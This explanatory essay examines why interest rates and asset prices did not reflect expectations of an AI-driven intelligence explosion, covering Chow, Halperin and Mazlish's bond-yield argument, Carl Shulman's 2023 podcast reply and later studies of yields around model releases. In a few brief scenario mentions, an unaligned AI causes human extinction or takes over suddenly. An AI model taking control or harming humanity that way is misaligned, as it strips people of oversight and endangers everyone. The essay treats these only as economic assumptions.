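# Why markets are not pricing an intelligence explosion: Carl Shulman's 2023 answer and the interest-rate argument

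## The interest-rate argument of January 2023

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, so that each round of progress comes faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. People who take it seriously think it could make the world economy grow many times faster than ever before, or end in human extinction. Investors who expected either outcome would have reason to trade differently, and their trades should move market prices. In early 2023, the most relevant prices showed no sign that investors expected either one.

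In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, posted *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect radical change from AI within 30 to 50 years. That June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Carl Shulman why markets were not pricing in such change, and Shulman replied that the market was partway through correcting itself.

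The post is more about the results of an intelligence explosion than the explosion itself. Chow and colleagues consider two cases of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They use "aligned" for AI that causes explosive growth, which theyatttribute to the world economy growing at least 30% a year, following the researcher Tom Davidson, and "unaligned" for AI that causes human extinction. Both terms are usually broader in AI safety, where an aligned system is one that pursues the goals people intended, whatever its effect on growth.

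### Why growth and extinction both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, or what a lender gains in purchasing power. Many governments sell inflation-linked bonds (TIPS in the US), whose payments rise with prices. The yield on such a bond, the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures, is therefore a market measure of the real interest rate. A 30-year bond bought in 2022 repays its buyer in 2052, so its price depends on how much buyers expect to want money by then.

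Economists connect this rate to growth through the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, both over the same period. The rate at which people discount the future is ρ (rho), which reflects both impatience and the chance of being dead by then. How much people care about keeping their consumption even over time is measured by σ (sigma). With a high σ, an extra dollar loses most of its value to someone who has become richer.

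Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. An economy growing at 2% a year then has a real interest rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If everybody were certain that growth would rise to 30%, the rate would be 31%. In the data they collected for the post, real rates never exceeded 5%.

A person who expects to be rich next year has little reason to save this year, and may prefer to borrow against that future wealth. When many people reason this way, they want to borrow more and lend less, so the interest rate rises until the amount people want to borrow equals the amount others will lend.

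Expected extinction also raises real interest rates, through ρ, because people have no use for savings they won't live to spend. In the post's deliberately extreme example, someone sees a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. At a real rate of zero, a $10 loan costs that person only $5 in expectation, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. Smaller risks raise the real rate almost one for one, so a yearly extinction risk of 5% adds about five percentage points.

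This savings channel is the core of the argument. A separate investment channel would also raise rates, because firms that expect high returns borrow more and lenders demand higher returns. Halperin added it later, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026. He said that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up.

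The Ramsey rule leaves out uncertainty, which can lower interest rates because people who fear a bad outcome save as a precaution. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that followed the post in November, gives a version of the rule for growth that varies around its average. Written with the post's σ (the paper uses its inverse), the rate is r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v, where v is the variance of growth. News about AI could therefore reduce interest rates if it made the future much less predictable while adding little to average growth. The effect is modest when σ is 1, since a standard deviation of ten percentage points in growth lowers the rate by half a percentage point.

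The same paper considers a wider range of models, including ones in which people cannot borrow freely and ones with overlapping generations. The link between growth and interest rates holds in most of them, but fails where growth does not reduce the value of an extra dollar. For example, if people care only about how their consumption compares with everybody else's, a boom that benefits everyone equally gives nobody a reason to save less. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new goods could have a similar effect, because people would always have something new worth buying. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. The link between growth and rates would also hold if households were shortsighted, as long as financial markets were forward-looking.

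### What the model predicts

Nobody is certain when transformative AI will come, so the 31% figure is only an illustration. To get a usable number, Chow and colleagues built a model that allows for uncertainty about both the date and the outcome. The dates come from Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and when computers would match it. Cotra's 2022 forecast, once smoothed, gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. In the model, the economy grows at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned and humanity dies out, a figure taken from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year.

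With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate rises to 5.9%. The actual 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

The increase is only three points, despite the jump from 3% to 31%, because the model weighs each possible future by how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. After years of 30% growth, a bond payment is worth almost nothing to its owner, and after extinction it is worth nothing. The price of a 30-year bond therefore depends almost entirely on the futures in which transformative AI has not arrived, which have a combined chance of about 37% on Cotra's yearly figures. A buyer who expects to care about the money in only 37% of cases wants roughly 3.4 points of extra interest a year. The split between good and bad outcomes hardly matters, because the payment is worth so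 little in either. When the authors moved the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The arrival date matters far more. The table shows how much higher the predicted 30-year real rate is than in a world without transformative AI, for different beliefs about when it will arrive.

| Belief about transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
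|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

The last two rows assume that the same yearly probability continues after the date given. Actual real rates were far lower. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and was below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years, and that they did not expect it as early as Cotra's forecast either.

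The first of these conclusions is much safer. Even without AI, the model's rate of 2.8% is 1.2 points above the real one. The authors attribute this to the model's simplicity, such as its lack of precautionary saving, and ask readers to look at the differences between scenarios rather than the levels. But the error is about as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Real rates had also climbed by two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which the authors attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. With swings that large, a moderate probability of transformative AI in the 2040s would be very hard to detect in rates, while even odds of it by 2027 would be impossible to miss. Halperin made a similar distinction when he told the Mercatus Center that growth of 5% a year would be hard to infer from interest rates, and that the argument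 rules out only the extreme scenario at a short horizon.

### The evidence that rates follow growth

The argument assumes that real interest rates rise when people expect growth, which economists have found surprisingly difficult to confirm. Most historical bonds pay fixed sums, so researchers have to guess what inflation buyers expected to work out a real rate. Chow and colleagues avoided the guess by using inflation-linked bonds from Britain since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the US since 1999. They plotted the real rate at a given date against economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years, and found that higher rates went with higher later growth. They found a similar pattern in a larger set of ordinary bonds, from 39 countries since 1954, using interest rates and growth that were not adjusted for inflation, but they regard this as significantly weaker evidence.

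They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They ran no formal statistical tests. The periods overlap, the four economies tend to boom and slump together, and both series change slowly, so the charts contain far fewer independent observations than dots. The correlation also cannot show that growth expectations cause the rates, because ageing populations and longer retirements were affecting rates in the same decades. The authors advise against reading the fitted line literally, but doing so would turn the 1.6% US ten-year real rate of late 2022 into a forecast of 2.6% growth a year for the next decade.

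No data series tracks the likelihood of extinction, so the post relies on evidence from individuals whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they do not show that a whole bond market would react to a risk shared by everybody. Cold War surveys might have come closer to showing this, but the post and the November paper describe them inconsistently. In the post, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, while in the November paper most of the correlations run the other way.

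That paper gave stronger evidence for the link between growth and rates. Chow and colleagues obtained ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, and adjusted bond yields for the risk of government default. In the inflation-linked data, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. When they compared changes over time instead of levels, which they consider more reliable, the average was 0.53 points. Every estimate was positive. A slope of 0.53 is about half what the post's model assumes, but if it held at extreme values, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would still raise the real rate by about 15 points.

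The data can't show whether the relationship between growth expectations and interest rates would hold at 30% growth, because no country in the data expected anything close to that. Growth expectations also explain little of the variation in rates, with 21% to 27% in the best case and 10% or less in the comparisons of changes. The authors planned to test whether growth expectations cause higher rates by using announcements of new patents as surprise good news about growth. They cite the result in their introduction, but in the section meant to contain it they write only that the work is in progress.

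By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract still claimed that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, summarise the paper's main finding more cautiously, as a positive correlation across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth. Earlier studies had mostly found a weak or negative relationship, but Andrews and Farboodi note that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The horizon matters because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy over a year or two, so high rates and low growth appear together. Over ten years that effect fades, and the influence of growth on rates can become visible. A further version of the paper, from June 2026,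 also discusses precautionary saving, and an appendix lists the kinds of model in which faster growth would leave real rates flat or lower.

### Long timelines or a mispriced market

If the theory is right, low rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next few decades and investors know it, or that investors are badly wrong. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. A trader who spots a mispriced bond buys or sells it until the mistake is gone. They cite cases in which prices seemed to reflect information that few people had. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices appear to have pointed to the responsible contractor before any definitive information was public. Shares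 in lithium producers rose 461% after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. On this view, someone who expects transformative AI within ten years should treat the bond market as a reason to expect it later. Chow and colleagues still call their argument one model among several that a forecaster should weigh.

The post suggests two ways for anyone still convinced that AI will arrive soon to act on their disagreement with the market. The first is to bet that real rates will rise, most simply by selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back after the price has fallen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about making such a bet. The second, which works even if the market never corrects, is to borrow at the low rate and spend the money now, for example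 on AI safety research.

Chow and colleagues estimate how much money is involved using a bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, with an average duration of four years. In the model, Cotra's forecast raises yields by three points, which would cut the value of these bonds by 3 × 4 = 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of that sensitivity, so if only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues round down to $1 trillion. By the same rule, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose 60%. The rule exaggerates the effect of so large a rise, and a fall of around 45% is more realistic, but an individual who had bet against the fund would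 still make an exceptional profit.

The authors acknowledge two risks in the bet. Rates can fall before they rise, forcing a short seller to close the position at a loss. An unaligned AI could also take over so abruptly that bond prices have no time to adjust. They think this second risk justifies not betting only for someone who expects both that the takeover will be very sudden and that the market will not anticipate it.

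### Why not look at share prices?

Chow and colleagues prefer interest rates to share prices, such as those of the chipmaker Nvidia or of Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Their main objection to share prices is that the two kinds of transformative AI affect them in opposite ways. The prospect of aligned AI may raise share prices, while the prospect of extinction lowers them, so prices might barely change if investors thought both were possible. Either prospect raises interest rates.

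Even if investors expected only good outcomes, they might not value AI companies highly. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits, and a government might seize a technology this powerful. The winner might also be a company whose shares the public cannot buy, such as OpenAI in 2023.

Explosive growth has two opposing effects on share prices: it raises future profits, and it raises the interest rate at which those profits are discounted. If profits grow at the rate g forever and the interest rate is r, a share's price is its current yearly payout divided by r − g. Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, so the denominator becomes ρ + (σ − 1)g. Faster growth therefore lowers the price relative to the payout if σ is above 1, raises it if σ is below 1, and has no effect at the post's value of σ = 1. (One sentence of the paper reverses this condition, but its numerical example is correct.)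 Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1. According to the paper, research in macroeconomics usually puts it above 1 and research on asset prices usually puts it below.

These objections apply more strongly to the general level of share prices than to differences between companies. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a separate paper from June 2023, also treats low interest rates as a sign that investors do not expect transformative AI, but it looks at asset prices too. If investors did expect it, shares in companies that own or supply the technology should be expensive, and shares in companies it could replace should be cheap. Such a gap could reveal that investors expect aligned AI even if the market as a whole had not moved, but not that they expect extinction, which would make all shares equally worthless.

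## Shulman's answer in June 2023

Patel brought up interest rates in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of a seven-hour podcast interview, after more than two hours of discussion about AI takeover and the far future. In the first half, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Patel had introduced Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

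Patel called Shulman's picture of the future "pretty wild" and listed three kinds of outside evidence that seemed to count against it: the interest-rate argument, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus, and economists' usual reply that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would stop AI from causing explosive growth. He asked Shulman what was making all of them wrong.

Shulman answered that some Metaculus forecasts for human-level AI were "shockingly soon". The forecasters disagreed with him more about the danger, putting the chance of an AI disaster at a few percent or less, compared with his 20%. AI researchers surveyed at machine-learning conferences expected human-level AI several decades later, but their answers changed so much with the wording of the question that Shulman doubted most of them had thought hard about it. A modest majority of them accepted the general argument for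 an intelligence explosion.

Shulman said that standard growth models commonly predict explosive growth once they include AI, but that even economists who study AI had mostly not combined those models with measurements from AI research. He conceded that his views were "contrarian and not widely held", and that almost nobody examined the question through models as detailed as his. He expected more people to adopt his views as AI advanced, but admitted that this prediction was no extra evidence for them, since anyone who believes a claim and thinks the facts will become visible must expect others to eventually agree.

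Shulman's remark in this exchange was about people in general, though "Most investors do not take it seriously" is a fair summary of his position. He wrote about investors more directly on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to Jakob's *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023). After talking to investors and reading their statements, he concluded that the people who set the prices of AI shares "largely don't have short AI timelines", and that this was even more true of the much larger bond market.

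### The growth model behind the answer

In his models, Shulman compares how fast research results grow with how fast the labour behind them grows. His simplest example is computer hardware. Over the period that the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* covers, the computing power that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the labour needed to keep improving it rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is just over four, so each doubling of labour came with between four and five doublings of computing power.

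Shulman thinks progress would speed up if AI did the research, though some people read the 18-fold rise as a sign that it will run out. Twice the computing power could run twice as many AI researchers, while the next doubling would need only about 16% more of them. It would therefore take about 58% as long as the last one (1.16 ÷ 2), and the one after that would be shorter still. This holds only if no other input becomes a bottleneck, which Shulman accepts could happen.

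Shulman expects software to lead the process because a better program can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards.

### Higher rates, but AI shares first

Patel then asked whether Shulman expected interest rates to rise in the coming years. Shulman said yes, but his reason was the investment channel rather than the savings channel Patel had described, in which people who expect to be rich or dead soon save less. If an AI company can double its capital in a short time, and then double it again faster, investors who notice will demand a much higher return on their money.

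Shulman gave no figures, but an example shows the size of the effect. Capital that doubles in two years returns about 41% a year, because 1.41 × 1.41 is roughly 2. Someone who lends $100 at 2% has $104 after two years, while someone who puts the same $100 into the AI company has $200. A lender who expected that return from the company would not lend at 2%. The company could pay lenders any rate below about 41% and still profit. If the next doubling took one year, that limit would rise to 100%.

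Shulman added the condition that companies or coalitions must compete for money and computing power. A single dominant company could borrow at ordinary rates and keep the gains, because nobody would be bidding against it. With competition, governments would also have to pay higher interest on their bonds once their usual lenders had somewhere better to put their savings.

Investors could demand higher interest rates without being certain of an intelligence explosion. Suppose they saw a 10% chance that capital would double in two years and otherwise expected it to earn 2% a year. The average return would be about 6.6% a year, well above any real rate in the data that Chow and colleagues collected. Investors who dislike risk would still accept somewhat less on a safe bond, and rates would rise only if the AI industry could absorb enough of their money.

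Shulman expected the first signs to appear in the valuations of AI companies and chip makers, and said there had already been some effect. In the 2010s he and others had worked out which companies would benefit if his view of AI were right. He went through the supply chain: ASML, which makes the machines for chip factories; TSMC, which runs the factories; chip designers such as Nvidia and the part of Google that designs its own AI chips; and software companies, from the big technology firms to OpenAI and DeepMind. He said that choosing shares this way had beaten the market.

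That is weak evidence because Shulman gave no returns, no exact date and no list of the companies originally selected. When Patel asked whether the same companies still looked best, Shulman replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had not existed at the time of the original analysis, so the companies he named on the podcast cannot be exactly the same ones. He said he had invested in the broader industry but, to avoid conflicts of interest, not in any AI laboratory.

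He also said the gains so far fell well short of what his view implied. If investors believed AI would make the world economy soar within ten years, AI companies together "should be worth a large fraction of the global portfolio", meaning everything that investors own. They were not, so Shulman accepted that his view was "contrary to the efficient market hypothesis". He called it "a true hypothesis that the market is in the course of updating on". He thought prices already reflected part of the coming growth in AI, but that AI would go further than investors expected.

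### How this differs from the interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues inferred from bond yields that investors in 2023 did not expect an intelligence explosion. Shulman had reached the same conclusion by asking investors. He thought they were wrong, while Chow and colleagues leaned towards trusting the market's low rates.

The two channels differ most in how extinction risk affects interest rates. In the savings channel, a higher risk of extinction raises rates, as faster growth does. In the investment channel, investors demand higher returns because they expect to collect them, so extinction risk doesn't raise rates. If rates rose only through the investment channel, the one Shulman described, they could reflect belief in aligned AI but not fear of unaligned AI. In standard economic models the two channels operate together, because the interest rate has to be acceptable to both savers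 and the companies that invest. Shulman's version therefore adds to the interest-rate argument rather than refuting it.

The two sides disagree more sharply about which prices to watch. In a comment on Jakob's post, Shulman called interest rates "a bad and lagging indicator vs AI stocks". He said the investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were buying AI shares instead of betting on rates, because the returns were better. They also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, which resembles the advice from Chow and colleagues to borrow while rates are low. If these investors put their money into a few dozen companies and trade little in a bond market worth many trillions of dollars, share prices will respond long before bond yields do.

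In an appendix to their post, Chow and colleagues had called it "simply futile" to read AI timelines from share prices. Shulman's comments answer two of their objections. A government might want to seize the technology, but it would need computing power and talent to build powerful AI, so it would have a reason to promise to pay those who provide them and to keep that promise. And shares can rise even if AI eventually kills everybody, as long as enough buyers expect ownership to keep its value. A reader answered another objection, that the winner might not be a public company, by noting that most chip companies are public and hard to displace, so they should profit whichever laboratory wins.

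Chow and colleagues partly agreed. In a reply to comments on *AGI and the EMH*, they wrote that shares could still be a good way to bet on short timelines, even though they were a poor measure of market expectations. An investor who believes in short timelines can buy Nvidia shares without knowing how much of the price already reflects AI, but anyone trying to infer the market's forecast from that price has to know this.

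The deepest disagreement is over how much weight market opinion deserves. Chow and colleagues treat it as strong evidence, while Shulman cares more about whether the people setting prices have studied the question. The most prominent comment on the post put his side more bluntly than he did. Its author thought traders had no estimate at all of the probability of transformative AI, so prices could not reveal one.

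Chow and colleagues replied that this would be an argument against ever betting on a market to correct itself, since everyone who thinks they have an edge believes they have seen something others missed. They also named investors who had thought about it. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AI to match human abilities within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund because he expected superintelligence by 2047.

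Shulman also mentioned Wood but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that investors like Wood controlled tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, which was too little to set prices even in the chip industry. So both sides accept that some wealthy investors were believers, but they disagree about how much money it takes to correct a price. Neither offered an estimate.

### Is the market really updating?

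In an efficient market, only news moves prices, and nobody can predict whether the news will be good or bad. Shulman's claim that the market is "in the course of updating" implies that prices will keep moving in a direction he can already predict. He is therefore claiming that the market is making a lasting mistake, and the good performance of AI shares is not enough to establish that.

If a company will be worth $100 a share if AI causes explosive growth and $10 if it does not, investors who see a 5% chance of explosive growth will pay $14.50 (ignoring interest and risk). If they later see a 20% chance, they will pay $28, and anyone who bought at the earlier price will have nearly doubled their money before any explosive growth has happened. Shulman's selection from the 2010s would have beaten the market whether investors were wrong at 5% and slowly corrected themselves, or were right at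 5% and then received surprisingly good news, such as the success of ChatGPT.

So "updating" describes the mistake without explaining it. The explanation has to come from the rest of Shulman's answer, mainly his claim that few people have worked through the relevant models. His best evidence is the history of AI research. He said that for years technology companies and universities spent far too little on computing power for neural networks, the kind of AI that now dominates, and only realised their error over the previous decade. These experts had a great deal to gain from being right, and they knew much more about AI than bond traders do. But markets differ from university departments because anybody can buy shares that look too cheap, whereas nobody could make money by betting against a field's neglect of neural networks.

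Readers of the post by Chow and colleagues argued about the market's response to COVID-19, a case in which traders did have that opportunity. US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020, although a post on the same forum had warned about the virus on 26 January. One reader took this as proof that the market had been slow. Another replied that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors had reacted as soon as there was good evidence of international spread. Even on the harsher reading, the market was less than four weeks late, whereas Shulman's argument requires it to be years late. The comparison is not entirely fair to him, because a trader who bet on the pandemic found out within weeks whether the bet was right, while one who bet on an intelligence explosion in the 2010s could have waited more than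 a decade.

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman said that TSMC and ASML were still underestimating demand from AI. He also described how companies can invest too little without being ignorant. TSMC had survived busts that put competitors with too many factories out of business, so its managers had good reason to expand only when they were confident of selling the chips. This helps to explain a shortage of chips but not a low share price, because an investor who thinks TSMC is too cautious can buy its shares without building anything.

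Investors can also go bankrupt before market prices reflect their view, especially if they borrow. Shulman later became director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund launched in 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner to bet on AI. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reported that the fund made 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and that Shulman had once worked at the investor Peter Thiel's fund Clarium Capital. By July 2026 Situational Awareness had gained more than 1,000% since its launch and held $45 billion in assets, according to Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. When chip shares then fell, the fund, which had reportedly used leverage of up to 400%, had to sell its leveraged shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, and its assets dropped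 to around $10 billion. An investor who holds four dollars of shares for every dollar of their own loses everything if prices fall by 25%, even if prices later recover.

Losses like these can leave a wrong price in place, because they drive the people most willing to bet against it out of the market. But the fund's size counts against part of Shulman's explanation, because it shows that by 2026 the people who shared his view were no longer too few or too poor to trade on a large scale.

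Shulman's claim about rates is hard to disprove because he gave no date or figure for the rise and made it depend on investors noticing the intelligence explosion. If rates stay low, he can say that investors have not noticed yet. If they rise, the cause may be unrelated to AI, as in 2022. The order of events is easier to check, since a large AI-driven rise in real rates before any rise in AI valuations would contradict him. He would also be wrong if AI did most AI research and progress still did not speed up.

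Shulman suggested a more measurable sign in the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. In the past, he said, doubling computing power increased the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%. If AI is on its way to replacing human workers across the economy, each doubling should eventually at least double revenue. Revenue depends on what customers pay rather than on what investors believe, so this test could count against Shulman's view even while AI shares were rising.

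## Whether bond yields show what investors believe about AI

Patel, Shulman and the three economists all assumed that investors who believed in transformative AI would push interest rates up. Since 2023, some critics of this assumption have argued that well-informed investors have little reason to correct a rate they think is too low. Others have argued that good news about AI could push rates down, and US government bond yields did fall around the release of major AI models.

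### A bet that pays too late

The forum post that Shulman commented on in 2023 accepts the premise that money will be almost useless after transformative AI, because its owners will be either dead or enormously rich. Anyone who won a bet on early AI would therefore collect the money just as it became almost useless. The post's example is a machine that pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Nobody would pay for the machine on the day before AI arrives, because the $100 will be useless. Nobody would pay for it a day earlier either, because they would know that they could not resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to today.

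An investor who expects AI soon could spend more, but one person's spending cannot move the interest rate. The post puts the world's assets at $500 trillion or more, so someone who spent $1 billion would use up at most 0.0002% of them. Its author thought that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved, so long-term rates would reflect the beliefs of well-off savers rather than those of the best-informed investors. A reader of the appendix on share prices by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that fund managers earn money by picking assets that will rise, and that nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings.

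The trade proposed in *AGI and the EMH* avoids part of this problem because it is a bet on interest rates, which can pay off as soon as other investors change their minds. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040, and expects bond investors to price it in by 2032, would have eight years to enjoy the profit. The economists also argued that a rich minority could move rates without tens of millions of others, because prices reflect investors' views roughly in proportion to their wealth.

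The forum author accepted that the bet could pay early, but pointed out that this would require other savers to expect transformative AI well before it arrives and respond by saving less. An investor could be right about AI and wrong about other savers. In September 2025, Halperin conceded a similar point on the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, saying that markets are worse at pricing distant events because correcting a mistake means holding a position for years. For example, four years before a US presidential election, betting markets overstate the chances of implausible candidates because few people want to tie up their money for that long to bet against them. Halperin also said that a debate with Aschenbrenner had inspired the original post, and that Aschenbrenner expected rates to rise eventually as bond traders "wake up".

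So long-term rates could stay too low for years even if some investors knew they were too low. The objection is weaker if property keeps its value after transformative AI, which Shulman expected and the forum author agreed was more realistic. In either case, if expecting transformative AI raises rates at all, low rates would still show that the owners of most of the world's savings did not expect it.

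### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether investors react to AI by looking at changes in bond yields instead of their level. They took 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They measured how US government bond yields moved from 15 trading days (about three weeks) before each release to 15 after, and from 30 before to 30 after. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so many of these windows overlap. They therefore used a regression that estimates the average change on each day relative to a release and counts a day towards every release whose window includes it.

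Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks after it. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the fall began early because of leaks, since some outsiders see models in advance. For example, the testing organisation METR had GPT-4.5 seven days early. Seven days covers only part of the 10 to 15 trading days, so rumours would have to explain the rest.

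Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample. To estimate how often chance alone would produce such falls, one test repeats the analysis on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. This test assumes that labs choose their release dates more or less at random within a year. A second test drops that assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave similarly throughout the period, and it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

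They also split the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives p-values, each the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no connection with yields. Economists usually call a value below 0.05 significant. They tested 12 combinations of bond type and maturity, some of which could look significant by luck, so the p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

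| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all releases, only the random-date test in the shorter window gives a significant result. The evidence is much stronger for releases that brought the forecast date forward, where three of the four p-values are below 0.05. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more the further a release pulled the date forward (p = 0.003), but this relationship was not significant in the longer window (p = 0.441). The paper attributes the longer window's weaker results to unrelated news during that period. That is plausible, but a finding that depends this much on the choice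 of window is not yet secure.

The result held up under several checks. One release date, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which affected bond prices for reasons unrelated to AI. Dropping any single date made little difference. Dropping two or three left the direction unchanged, although for some combinations the result was no longer statistically significant. Long-term yields also fell more around the 17 releases than around random selections of central bank meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or government bond auctions.

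Share prices showed no clear effect. Nvidia shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, mostly moved as they did around random dates, whichever way the forecast had shifted. This fits poorly with Shulman's expectation that AI shares would respond before interest rates did. But share prices swing far more than bond yields, so a moderate reaction would be harder to detect.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) compared 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effect was roughly zero when both kinds were pooled. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, whereas that split produces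 the strongest results in Andrews and Farboodi's paper. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, the difference remained but was less statistically significant.

Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why releases of one kind would make explosive growth seem closer and the other further away. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise rates, or that release dates may coincide with other market movements. Until somebody explains the contrast, the falls in yields around closed-model releases are only moderate evidence that bond investors are responding to AI progress.

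### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Both the savings channel and the investment channel imply that faster progress towards transformative AI should raise rates, so those falls, if they are real, are in the wrong direction. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, had already found an average fall of more than 0.12 points around releases in 2023 and 2024. That September, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted a later abstract, titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and answered the question with one word, "No". The July 2026 version has almost the opposite emphasis, concluding that investors may take transformative AI seriously, since otherwise releases should not move government bond prices at all.

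The negative answer comes from interpreting the falls in yields with a standard model like the Ramsey rule, in which lower rates mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance. With σ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these declines add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. The yearly probability could fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high, and Cotra's forecast puts it at about that level in the early 2030s. Investors would have had to start with beliefs like Cotra's and then abandon them as AI improved, unless news between releases restored those beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

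A change in the chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. Such an outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio rose at long maturities, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation. Greater uncertainty about growth seems to have played little part, because in the paper's model it would have lowered rates more at longer horizons, and the data showed no such pattern.

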